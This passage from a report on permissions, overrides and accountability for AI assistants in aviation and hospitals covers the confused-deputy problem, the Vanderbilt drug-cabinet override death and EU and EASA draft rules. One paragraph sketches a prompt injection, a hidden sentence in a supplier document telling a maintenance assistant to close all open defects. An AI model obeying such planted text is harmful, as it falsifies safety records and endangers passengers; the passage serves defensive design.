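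This is the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide rights misuses them for someone with few. The records system applied its rule correctly, but to the assistant instead of Dev, so Dev did not have to steal a password or break into anything.

The remedy is that an agent should hold no more permission than the person it is acting for. If *P(u)* is the set of the user's permissions and *P(a)* is the set of the agent's, the agent may use only those in both sets:

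*allowed = P(u) ∩ P(a)*

Dev does not have permission to close defects, so the agent does not have it either while working for him. The permission check works only if the agent passes on Dev's identity with each command, and a single shared account does not identify him.

Someone other than the user can misuse the agent. Bilal and colleagues point out that an attacker who can influence an authorised agent does not have to break into the tools it controls. The attacker can put instructions in a support ticket, a manual or a system log for the agent to read. For example, a supplier's document could contain a hidden sentence telling the assistant to mark all open defects as closed. The attempt fails if the assistant reads it while working for Dev, but the set rule permits the action if the assistant is working for Ewa, who is entitled to close defects.

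An agent should therefore usually have fewer permissions than its user. To help Ewa with the radar, it needs permission to read the task and draft a log entry. It doesn't need permission to sign for her, and it makes sense to exclude signing from delegation altogether, even if delegating it would be convenient.

Delegated permission should also end when the reason for it ends. If Ewa's shift finishes at six and her agent is still updating records at ten past, a check made at five is out of date. Checking her status before every action would solve this, but it could stop the agent halfway through an edit and leave the record inconsistent. The software should finish or reverse the current edit, then pass the rest of the job to the engineer who has taken over.

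### Which team approves which action

A problem in a large organisation can involve systems that belong to several teams, and an employee's authorisation in one team is not enough to change another team's equipment. Bilal and colleagues recommend an authority matrix for such incidents, because networking, security, application and infrastructure teams may control different tools and policies. The following matrix is an invented example for an airline whose maintenance records have become slow to load.

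| Proposed action | What the agent may do alone | Who must approve the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Search the system logs | Run the search | Nobody |
| Move traffic to a backup connection | Draft the change and test it in a simulator | Network team |
| Open a port in the firewall | Draft the change | Security team |
| Restart the records software | Draft the request | Records team, once maintenance control confirms that no engineer is signing off work |

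In the last row, a network engineer's approval would not be enough, because a restart might be harmless to the network but erase an entry that an aircraft engineer is typing. A useful matrix would also name a deputy for each approver, since the records team may be unavailable when the software fails.

Bilal and colleagues found little evidence about how such arrangements work in practice. Their review covers 185 publications and other documents, of which 28 directly evaluate LLM systems, models or benchmarks for running networks and other computer services. Only 13 of those 28 concern working operational systems, five of which can draft changes or carry out limited ones. None of the five was evaluated on the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and reversing it if it failed.

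The review also found no study whose main purpose was to follow, over a long period, the people who use these agents. Some studies asked staff whether a diagnosis looked correct or was easy to read, and one system has operators confirm that it has understood their instructions. These checks don't show whether operators still read proposals carefully after six months, or can still diagnose a fault when the agent is unavailable. The review did not have two people screen each publication independently, so it may have missed something, but a large body of such research would be hard to overlook.

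They suggest regular manual exercises and replays of past incidents to keep skills from fading. They also suggest sending fewer approval requests that contain little information, because such requests encourage people to approve by habit. An employer could test for that habit by planting faulty proposals, as in the simulator test suggested for SMART, and repeat the test after staff have worked with the agent for a year.

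## The Vanderbilt medication death: an override in routine use

Staff who bypass a check by habit remove it, rather than only weakening it as habitual approval does. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used the override on a computerised medicine cabinet to get a sedative that was not urgent. She took out a paralysing drug by mistake, and the patient died. The cabinet only matched typed letters against a list of drug names, so it was not AI, but it controlled access by role and had an exception for emergencies. An AI adviser in safety-critical work will probably need such an exception too.

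### From the order to the emergency call

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered the hospital on 24 December with a bleed in the brain. Two days later she went for a PET scan and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. According to the federal inspection report, *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), from CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, an order for the sedative Versed entered the system at 2:47 pm and a pharmacist verified it two minutes later.

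ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203* reproduces the inspectors' interviews with staff. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was on duty as a "help-all nurse", who assists colleagues as needed, and had a trainee with her. The patient's own nurse asked Vaught to take the Versed down to Radiology. Vaught could not find it among the patient's medicines because the cabinet listed the drug by its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list, vecuronium. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. The cabinet logged the withdrawal at 2:59.

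The nurse continued past several warnings. A red box on the screen stated that overrides were for STAT (immediate) orders. The vial's red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is also a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid, so she had to turn the vial round to find the mixing instructions. She told the inspectors that she did not re-check the name. She put the vial in a bag and wrote "Versed" on it.

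A technician told the inspectors that Radiology's nurses had declined to give the Versed because Murphey would need monitoring. Murphey's nurse then told the technician that monitoring would not be needed. Vaught gave the injection and left. The technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. One of them guessed that she lay there for 30 minutes before a transporter found her unresponsive. Going by the recorded times, it was probably slightly less, since the emergency call came at 3:29.

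Staff restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning, after doctors withdrew life support. Versed can also suppress breathing, so the monitoring that patients need after receiving it might have saved her even after the mix-up.

### How the cabinet authorised the withdrawal

In ordinary use, a nurse signs on to the cabinet, selects a patient and chooses from the medicines that a pharmacist has verified for that patient. The cabinet then releases the drug. This is a form of separation of duties, because the pharmacist checks the order before the nurse can act on it. The override lets her take a drug before that review, for cases where waiting could harm the patient. The hospital decides which drugs are on the override list.

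In simplified form, the cabinet releases drug *d* for patient *p* to nurse *n* if

*role(n) = 1 and [verified(d, p) = 1 or (override = 1 and listed(d) = 1)].*

The first term is 1 if the nurse's role gives access to the cabinet, including the override. The others record whether a pharmacist has verified the drug for this patient, whether the nurse has chosen the override, and whether the drug is on the list. Under Vanderbilt's policy on high-risk drugs, a nurse could skip the pharmacist's review only if delay would harm the patient. The formula has no term for this further condition. The cabinet displayed its red box, but the nurse had to judge whether delay would cause harm.

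| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Identity | The log named the right nurse |
| Role | Her role allowed overrides |
| Override list | Vecuronium was on it |
| Urgency | The screen displayed a warning but required no answer |
| Pharmacist's review | Complete for midazolam, bypassed for vecuronium |
| Name on the vial | The nurse did not read it |
| Barcode scan before the injection | Radiology did not have it yet |
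| Monitoring | Nobody stayed with the patient |

The identity check, the role check and the override list all worked as designed, so a fingerprint reader or a stronger password would have made no difference. But the role itself was vague. Vaught said the help-all nurse had no written job description. She was also treating a colleague's patient in a department she had never visited, and none of this affected what the cabinet allowed her to do.

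The hospital's computers already held some of the information that could have exposed the mistake. The patient had a verified order for midazolam and none for vecuronium. A message such as "this patient's order for Versed is listed as midazolam" would have removed the reason for the override.

### How an exception becomes routine

Vaught testified to the state nursing board that overrides were common at Vanderbilt, and that a 2017 upgrade to its electronic records was causing widespread delays at the cabinets. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that some experts say overrides happen every day at many hospitals. If the normal process is slow, overriding it saves time on every shift, and each override that causes no harm makes the next seem safer.

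Research on other hospitals describes the same drift toward routine overrides. The review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet for medicines* links unnecessary overrides to queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions, and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits. Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, found that even staff in a children's emergency department frequently used the override when there was no emergency.

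Overrides can make up a small percentage of withdrawals and still happen every day. Drug Topics' *Toolkit to evaluates automated dispensing station overrides* gives a rate of 0.78 per cent for one American health system in early fiscal 2022. If that is a share of all withdrawals, a hospital with 10,000 withdrawals a day would have 78 overrides a day. The health system could link only 32.5 per cent of its overrides to an order, which is more worrying. Some of the rest probably had a spoken order that nobody later linked to the override, but an override for the wrong drug would look the same in the data.

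Frequent warnings have a similar effect. People tend to stop paying attention to alerts when many of them turn out not to matter, which is known as alert fatigue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when someone enters a prescription. Average override rates ran from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. Overriding here means dismissing a warning, which is a smaller step than taking a drug without a pharmacist's review. Assessors judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Ignoring an alert was therefore often the right decision, which makes the alerts that do matter easy to miss. Vanderbilt's red box was also weak as a warning because it concerned the urgency of the order and did not mention paralysis.

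### Longer searches and shorter lists

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list on 1 March 2018 but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on it because a working group judged that doing without it in an emergency was the greater risk. Much of the original hazard therefore remained. After the inspection, the hospital planned a better change. The names of all four of its paralysing drugs would begin with "PARALYZING AGENT", and a nurse would have to type "PARA" to get one by override. The drugs would stay available in an emergency, but a nurse looking for a sedative would be unlikely to type that. A new warning states that the drug stops breathing and that the patient must be on a ventilator.

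The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, has recommended since 2019 that override searches require at least five letters. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found that staff had typed three letters or fewer in at least seven more mix-ups after Vaught's arrest that year, including one with the same two drugs. Both main cabinet makers have since added a five-letter option, but as of 2022 Omnicell cabinets accepted a single letter unless the hospital switched the option on.

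It is uncertain how much this helps. ISMP's president emeritus, Michael Cohen, expects five letters to prevent almost all such errors, because few cabinets stock two drugs with the same first five. ISMP's *Call to Action* is more cautious, citing a 2024 study of real lists of drug names in which the two most similar high-risk names on a list most often shared their first six letters. Both claims may be right, since one cabinet may hold far fewer drugs than a full list. But this evidence is only about spelling, and American hospitals don't have to report most drug mix-ups, so it is hard to tell whether patients have become safer.

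The longer search also causes problems when staff misspell drug names. Staff at one hospital chain typed "morfine" and misspelled tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot, so often that the chain posted reminders by the cabinets. A nurse near Atlanta spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. She would prefer hospitals to isolate the dangerous drugs and keep the existing search for the others, which is close to what Vanderbilt did with "PARA".

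ISMP now wants search software that responds to each letter typed and requires only enough letters to identify a single drug. For high-risk drugs, it also wants the nurse to select a reason or confirm that the patient is on a ventilator. Nurses can easily press an "I agree" button by reflex, but Vaught would have struggled to answer a question about a ventilator without noticing that something was wrong.

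### Who answered for the death

Vaught told the doctors about her mistake that afternoon, as soon as a colleague noticed the label on the leftover vial. Vanderbilt dismissed her about a week later. Inspectors arrived ten months after the death, in response to a complaint. CMS found that the hospital had not made the legally required report of the incident to the state health department, and that the patient's record did not show that anyone had told the county medical examiner about the wrong drug. WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say* reports that a doctor apparently called talk of a medication error "hearsay".

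Inspectors criticised the hospital as well as the nurse. The hospital's policies did not specify how or how often to monitor a patient after giving a high-risk drug, and its chart of such drugs omitted Versed. CMS warned that it would end the hospital's Medicare agreement on 9 December 2018 unless the hospital corrected the problems, according to *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error* (Becker's Hospital Review). The agency accepted a correction plan on 29 November, and the threat lapsed.

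The state took away Vaught's nursing licence, and prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale* reports that she received three years of probation.

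A state investigator testified that Vanderbilt had a "heavy burden of responsibility" for the error, but KFF Health News reports that the state sought penalties only against the nurse and that the hospital was not punished. Managers had put vecuronium on the override list, accepted a two-letter search and left the monitoring policy incomplete. The nurse's case is therefore closer to a moral crumple zone than the Überlingen convictions were, although she fully controlled whether she read the label.

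### Just culture

Just culture is an approach to discipline, common in aviation and health care, that bases the response on the person's conduct rather than the severity of the outcome. Someone who makes an honest slip gets support, and the organisation looks for ways to prevent a repeat. Someone who has drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger gets coaching, and the organisation removes whatever rewards the habit. Punishment is for recklessness, which means taking a risk the person knows is serious.

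The trial centred on much the same distinction. Prosecutors called the override reckless and listed the warnings she had passed. The defence argued that she was acting within the norm at Vanderbilt and that systemic problems were partly to blame, according to Court TV's *Former nurse guilty of homicide in medication error death*. The defence seems to have the better argument about the override, because if colleagues used it every day, her use of it is poor evidence that she knew she was taking a serious risk. But delays at the cabinet do not explain why she failed to read the name on the vial or why she left the patient alone.

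The verdict doesn't fit the just-culture scheme well. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person is aware of a risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person ought to have been aware of it. The jury acquitted her of recklessness and convicted her of criminal negligence, which just culture would probably treat as an error or a bad habit. This helps to explain why nurses were alarmed. EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case* reports warnings from nursing unions and the American Nurses Association about the legal repercussions, and a wider worry that nurses would fear prosecution for mistakes.

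Patient-safety specialists have reason to share that worry, since ISMP learns about mix-ups largely through voluntary reports from staff. WPLN's *Ex-Vanderbilt nurse found guilty of a lesser charge in patient death case* reports that Vaught expected people to become "leery about coming forward", but told reporters that "everyone is accountable for their actions". Accountability in this sense need not mean prison, but nobody at the hospital had to explain the override list in court as a defendant.

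### A narrower exception in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants also have an emergency exception, but with much tighter conditions. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications (its binding operating limits) in an emergency. A parallel rule for newer plants, published in the eCFR, sets out the tests. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would protect the public equally well.

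Paragraph (y) adds that at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that no one of lower rank may do so. The rule does not require two people, so a senior operator who thought of the action could presumably also approve it. In practice, an ordinary operator at the controls has to persuade somebody more senior first.

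Vaught's withdrawal of the drug would have failed the nuclear test for lack of urgency alone. The scan could not start until a radioactive tracer had circulated for an hour, and about half of that hour remained. The staff's alternative was to send the patient back to her ward and rebook the scan.

The comparison is limited because nurses need their exception for cardiac arrests, whereas a reactor crew might never use its own. Making nurses wait for a senior colleague each time would kill some patients. The captain's emergency authority leaves the decision to one person for a similar reason. A hospital could still require a senior colleague's approval for the few drugs that are deadly in the wrong patient, and let a single nurse override for the rest.

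### What an AI adviser's override needs

An AI system that refuses requests will sometimes be wrong, so its users need a way to override it. If it is often wrong, they will override it by habit. The first remedy is therefore to make the normal procedure work well enough that users rarely need the override. An LLM search would probably have recognised Versed as midazolam, and Vaught would then have had no reason to use the override.

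For the overrides that remain, the system should require a reason that somebody can check. If staff are given a blank text box, they will soon just type "urgent". ISMP suggests offering choices based on why each drug is on the override list. For vecuronium, these might include putting a patient on a ventilator, and would not include treating anxiety.

An override should release one item for one patient or aircraft and leave every other check in force. Vaught wanted only one sedative, but her override gave her access to a much larger set of drugs.

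Where time allows, a second person should confirm the action by checking the vial or the aircraft itself instead of the same screen. If nobody responds within a set time, the software should let the first person go ahead and record that no one answered. The permission should expire when the task or the emergency ends. Someone who was not involved should then review the action, preferably within a day, while people still remember what happened.

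Carla, the airport duty manager who stayed on because her relief was late and could not close the runway, could have used an override like this. She would select "relief not arrived" as her reason. The system would let her close that one runway but not reopen it, because a mistaken reopening could wreck an aircraft, while a mistaken closure would delay flights. Beth, who inspected the debris, would have 20 seconds to object. The permission would end when Carla's relief logged in, or after half an hour if Carla did not renew it.

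The next morning, a reviewer reads the entry and finds that Carla was right and the roster was wrong. If the same entry appears every Friday, the airport should fix the roster, because staff who have to override every week will eventually stop reading the screen.

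## Europe's draft rules for AI in aviation

European regulators are trying to settle who may use an AI adviser, who can override it and who is accountable for it before such software is common in cockpits, control rooms and hangars. Vanderbilt, by contrast, tightened the override on its medicine cabinets only after a patient had died. Most of what the regulators have published so far is draft rules or non-binding guidance.

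### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to follow those duties directly. For aviation, Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components. A safety component is, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people.

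An airline will therefore find its duties in aviation rules, which EASA drafts, and not in the Act. This avoids making manufacturers prove the same thing under two laws. It also lets the drafters adapt the Act's requirements, because they only have to take them into account, not copy them.

Article 108 refers only to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes two of the three articles that matter most for roles and accountability.

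| Article | What it requires | Does Article 108 refer to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Yes |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively during use: understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | Yes |
| 26 | The organisation using the system assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keeps its logs for at least six months | No, because it is in Section 3 |

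Of the Act's provisions, Article 26 comes closest to requiring that the right person be in charge of the software. EASA can still write a similar duty, and aviation already has detailed rules on staff qualifications. But Article 108 does not require anyone to link those qualifications to the use of an AI system.

The oversight requirements are also flexible. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, points out that systems need some functions only "where appropriate". These include built-in constraints that the system cannot override and guidance that helps the person in charge decide when to intervene.

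In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's dates. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by many EU product-safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Neither date applies directly to aircraft. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), but it binds the people who write aviation rules. There is not yet a date by which an AI assistant for a hangar's maintenance manuals must meet any requirement under that article.

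### Four levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with the end user (the pilot, controller or engineer who operates them). In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels, from background analysis to advanced automation. The agency's concept papers, which develop its thinking before it writes rules, divide the upper three levels into sub-levels.

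| Level | Who decides | Who can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Nobody, because the analysis has no link to a decision | Not applicable | Estimating engine emissions |
| 1A: augmentation | The person, with help in perceiving the situation | The person, by ignoring the software | Highlighting nearby aircraft in a camera image |
| 1B: assistance | The person, with help in choosing | The person, by rejecting the suggestion | Suggesting a radio frequency |
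| 2A: cooperation | The person sets the goal and the software carries out steps towards it | The person, at any time | Taxiing along a route the crew has chosen |
| 2B: collaboration | Both, with the software taking some decisions under supervision | The person, at any time | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: supervised advanced automation | The software | A remote person, after an alert | A delivery drone with a remote supervisor |
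| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | The software | Nobody | The same drone without a supervisor |

EASA's documents mention most of these tools or similar ones as use cases, but their placement here is an inference. The account of Level 3 is based on mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post summarising the opening chapters of the newest concept paper, so the details need checking against the paper.

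A single product can span several levels. A maintenance assistant that opens a page of the manual is probably at Level 1A. If it recommends one troubleshooting task over another, it is at 1B, and if it closes a defect in the records when an engineer tells it to, it is at 2A. A manufacturer therefore has to classify each function separately, or a function that changes records could be held only to the standard for a harmless search feature.

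The level also describes the authority the designers intend, not how people behave. SMART would be at Level 1B in Europe because managers can decline its recommendations. It would stay there even if they approved every one without checking.

### Listing the users and dividing the work

EASA published Concept Paper Issue 2 in March 2024 as non-binding guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It sets out objectives that an applicant, usually the manufacturer, can expect to meet when asking for approval.

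Under an early objective, the applicant lists every end user who will interact with the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including assumptions about training and qualifications. Under another, the applicant identifies each user's goals and main tasks. The applicant then writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, including how tasks are divided between them and the software.

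In the faulty weather radar example, a developer would list what Dev the mechanic, Ewa the licensed engineer and the captain may each do or decide. Writing this down should expose awkward questions early, such as whether the captain will see the assistant's output or only Ewa's entry in the log.

Other objectives deal with disagreement and mistakes. A system that works as a teammate should be able to accept and act on a user's rejection of its proposal, which takes more than a cancel button. If Ewa rejects a task because the aircraft has a different transceiver, the assistant should stop basing later suggestions on that task. The system should also be able to accept a change in who does which task. The design should make user errors less likely and give people a chance to detect those that still occur.

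Issue 2 covered over-reliance in its ethics assessment, alongside emotional attachment to a machine. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, shows that EASA has since moved over-reliance to human factors. That seems a better place for it, because human-factors specialists would normally watch people use the system to see whether they stay alert, whereas someone writing an ethics assessment can simply state that they will.

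### The first proposal and the missing second one

EASA published its first formal AI proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2. AI assurance is the evidence that a system performs its intended function safely, including evidence about its training data.

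The proposal turns many of the ideas in the concept papers into draft regulatory text, but keeps them general. A second proposal is meant to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Based on a list from EASA, the rules to be amended appear to include those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services, aerodromes and ground handling. The second proposal probably matters more to airlines and maintenance companies, because it should show which of their existing duties will change.

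EASA planned to publish its second proposal in 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, at which the end user may be in a remote location or not present at all. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

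The rules for LLMs are less clear. Issue 2 left LLMs for later, although the maintenance and cockpit assistants described earlier depend on them. According to mefby, Issue 3 brings them into scope and cautiously allows for general-purpose models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. If EASA keeps that approach, a developer might get approval for an LLM that finds a page of the manual long before getting approval for one that operates a fuel switch.

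### When a tool needs no qualification

Tool qualification is a formal demonstration that software is reliable enough for the way an organisation uses it. In its conference paper, EASA proposes a test for AI tools in approved organisations, such as manufacturers and maintenance companies. If people "fully and independently" verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If the organisation relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Aviation software standards have long applied a similar test to the programs that engineers use to write and check aircraft software.

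The same assistant could fall into either category, depending on whether someone verifies its output. If it lists five tasks and Ewa opens the right one in the controlled manual and works from that, she has verified the result. If it displays a torque value and Dev sets his wrench to it, the value has not been verified by anyone.

The exemption depends on what the reviewer really does. Suppose a tool produces *N* outputs, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones. The number of errors that get through is

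*N × e × (1 − d).*

With 1,000 outputs a month and an error rate of 2 per cent, the tool makes 20 mistakes a month. Using the same tool, reviewers who catch 95 per cent of the mistakes let one through, while reviewers who catch half let ten through. A company that claims the tool needs no qualification because an engineer checks everything therefore needs evidence for *d*, the share of mistakes reviewers catch, just as a manufacturer needs evidence for *e*, the tool's error rate.

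The principle seems to imply that this evidence belongs in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, though EASA's paper does not say so explicitly. The safety case would have to state how long a proper review takes, what the reviewer compares the output with, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. It would also have to cover staffing, because halving the number of reviewers may remove the reason for the exemption even if the software stays the same.

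Checking "independently" requires a reviewer to start from the manual, not from the sources the tool chose. A reviewer who carefully compared GPT-4.1's invented antenna procedure with the drawings it cited would still not have found the missing master-switch step.

"Fully" is a difficult standard to meet when the tool may have left something out. Xcert AI, one of the products at EASA's September conference, helps engineers work through certification requirements. Suppose such a tool lists ten requirements that apply to a new part. An engineer can check all ten, but to find an eleventh that the tool missed, she would have to go through the regulation herself, and the tool would then have saved her very little time.

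The time needed to verify a tool's output favours tools that lead people to a document they have to read anyway. An engineer who opens the right task must read it before doing the work, so verification adds almost no time. Checking a written answer against the manual would use up most of the time it saves, but without that check, EASA would want the tool qualified.

Some AI outputs cannot be checked by any human reviewer. A traffic manager, for example, cannot independently verify SMART's forecasts. Such software would therefore need its own evidence that it is trustworthy, and the manager's approval could not make up for missing tests.

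### The pilots' position and the case for more automation

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* is the joint position of ECA and IFALPA, the European and international federations of pilots' associations. The federations want AI to present pilots with options, never a fixed outcome, and to give the reasons for each option and the system's confidence in it. The pilot should choose an option, if any, start the action, and be able to override any automation that takes input from the AI.

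They argue that as long as pilots, controllers and engineers answer for the outcome, they need enough control and understanding to justify holding them accountable. If a pilot shared decisions with an AI system, it might be unclear who was liable, and people might start protecting themselves from blame instead of choosing the safest course. For example, a captain might follow a poor diversion recommendation because rejecting it would look worse in an inquiry.

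This is persuasive for diversions, where a crew has minutes to compare airports, but it goes too far when applied to everything. TCAS gives a single command because the crew has no time to compare options. A rule against fixed outcomes would seem to rule out an AI version of TCAS, even if tests showed it was safer.

People also fail at tasks that machines do well. Pilots comply poorly with TCAS commands, which is an argument for letting the aircraft fly the manoeuvre itself. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, plans to go further. In SESAR JU's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, automation would work within a defined scope and prompt a human operator to supervise when a situation becomes too complex for it. Humans and automation would share responsibility for safety and efficiency.

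That plan is weakest at the handover, when a controller who has spent most of her shift watching would receive the hardest problems with little warning and less practice than she has today. SESAR's shared responsibility also resembles the arrangement that worries the pilots, since software cannot lose a licence or give evidence in court.

EASA accepts part of each argument. It agrees that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, and mefby reports that Issue 3 would let such a system qualify for a slightly lower level of assurance, within firm limits. EASA's conference paper states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It says the person needs a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override and recover. In the paper's approach, regulators also ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

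That goes beyond a promise that a human always decides, but falls short of the pilots' demand that a human always has final authority. The two sides also disagree about what makes software acceptable. ECA and IFALPA consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for safety functions. EASA accepts that engineers may be unable to specify a learned system's behaviour completely, and relies on evidence about its data, its tests and the conditions in which it works. The pilots' standard would probably exclude most neural networks, while EASA's might allow a crew to use a system that nobody can fully explain, provided it has performed well enough in tests that resemble real operations.

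money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that EASA is preparing a survey on how far the public accepts AI systems that make recommendations or decisions, and whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. The answers could help with public acceptance but won't establish whether intervention works.

### A record that an investigator could use

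Europe's rules and drafts call for logs, mostly in general terms. Article 12 requires automatic records of events, but these must name the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under Issue 2, applicants should record the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the end user. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct reliably what an operator saw at any given time.

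The table shows a fuller record, using Ewa's deferral of the weather radar as an example. The last column separates existing requirements and published requests from inference.

| Item | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ewa, with her staff number | Maintenance rules require the identity of whoever signs; recording everyone who uses the assistant is inference |
| Role | B2 engineer, authorised for this type | Inference |
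| Duty status | On shift until 18:00, checked at 14:20 | Inference |
| Software version | Model, search index and settings | EASA includes configuration control in AI assurance; recording it for each decision is inference |
| Manual version | Revision 42, filtered for this tail number | Maintenance rules require current data; recording what the assistant searched is inference |
| Output | The exact tasks and cautions on the screen | ECA and IFALPA request it; Issue 2 asks for similar data |
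| Action | Radar switched off, label fitted, defect deferred | Maintenance rules require a record of the work |
| Reason | "No storms forecast on the route" | Inference |

The system should save the output as it appeared, because asking an LLM the same question a year later may produce a different answer. It should also save the time of each step and what the person opened. Ewa should give the reason herself, in her own words or from a short list, because a model could write a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with her thinking.

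Suppose the aircraft later flies into a thunderstorm with its radar off. If the record shows revision 41 when 42 was current, the investigator should ask who updates the index. If the assistant displayed the condition about storms and Ewa deferred the radar without checking the forecast, the investigator should examine her work and the time she had for it. If she checked the forecast and it changed after she signed, the investigator should ask what the captain knew. If the log contained only her name and the word "deferred", all three cases would look like her mistake.

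Article 26 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which would be too short. Inspectors arrived at Vanderbilt ten months after the death, and the BFU took nearly two years to publish its report on Überlingen. It seems more sensible to keep the assistant's record for as long as the maintenance record.

Detailed logs can also discourage people from using the system. ECA and IFALPA insist that data from pilots' work stay confidential and that nobody misuse it for criminal, administrative or commercial purposes. If engineers expect their manager to see every suggestion they reject, some will stop rejecting suggestions or will look things up on their own phones, where nothing is recorded. A company could let investigators see the full record and give managers only totals, such as the number of rejections for each task. Prosecutors may still obtain the full record where national law allows.

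### Roles in operation and responsibility at Level 3

The objective on end users requires a developer to list user roles during design, but it doesn't require the software to check that the person using it holds one of them. A developer could describe its users as "licensed engineers with type authorisation" and supply a tablet that anyone on the hangar shift can use.

The requirements closest to role-based authorisation concern computer security. ECA and IFALPA ask for strong authentication and strict access controls to keep attackers out, and EASA lists the information security rule among those to be amended. But a rule meant to keep intruders out would probably not stop Frank, the B1 engineer, from releasing an avionics job under his own login.

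The second proposal could close this gap by requiring operators to link each function of an AI system to the authorisations in their staff records. Maintenance companies already keep records of who may sign for what, so the proposal would not need a new scheme for identifying people. It would need exceptions for emergencies and a rule for when the roster is wrong.

Article 14 of the AI Act refers to oversight by natural persons, but Level 3B has no human supervisor, and better records cannot solve this problem. According to mefby, Issue 3 suggests "delegated oversight", in which an independent system provides oversight in place of a person. This may be a good engineering safeguard, but it is hard to see how it meets the wording of Article 14. Article 108 may still leave EASA enough room to accept it.

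Even at Level 3A, the supervisor may have little control. Suppose one person oversees 20 delivery drones, each of which sends an alert every ten hours on average, and each alert takes five minutes to resolve. That makes two alerts an hour. If they occur independently, the chance that another arrives while she is dealing with one is

*1 − e^(−2 × 5/60) = 0.15,*

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. About one alert in seven would therefore leave her with two drones in trouble at once. A thunderstorm could trigger a dozen together, because drones in the same area meet the same weather.

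If a drone crashes, the person supervising it is the obvious one to blame, though she may have had no chance to prevent the crash. The operator's accountable manager decided how many drones she would supervise. The manufacturer trained the software and set the threshold for alerts, and the regulator accepted the evidence for both. EASA's conference paper lists questions for regulators to ask applicants, including who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it does not answer that question.
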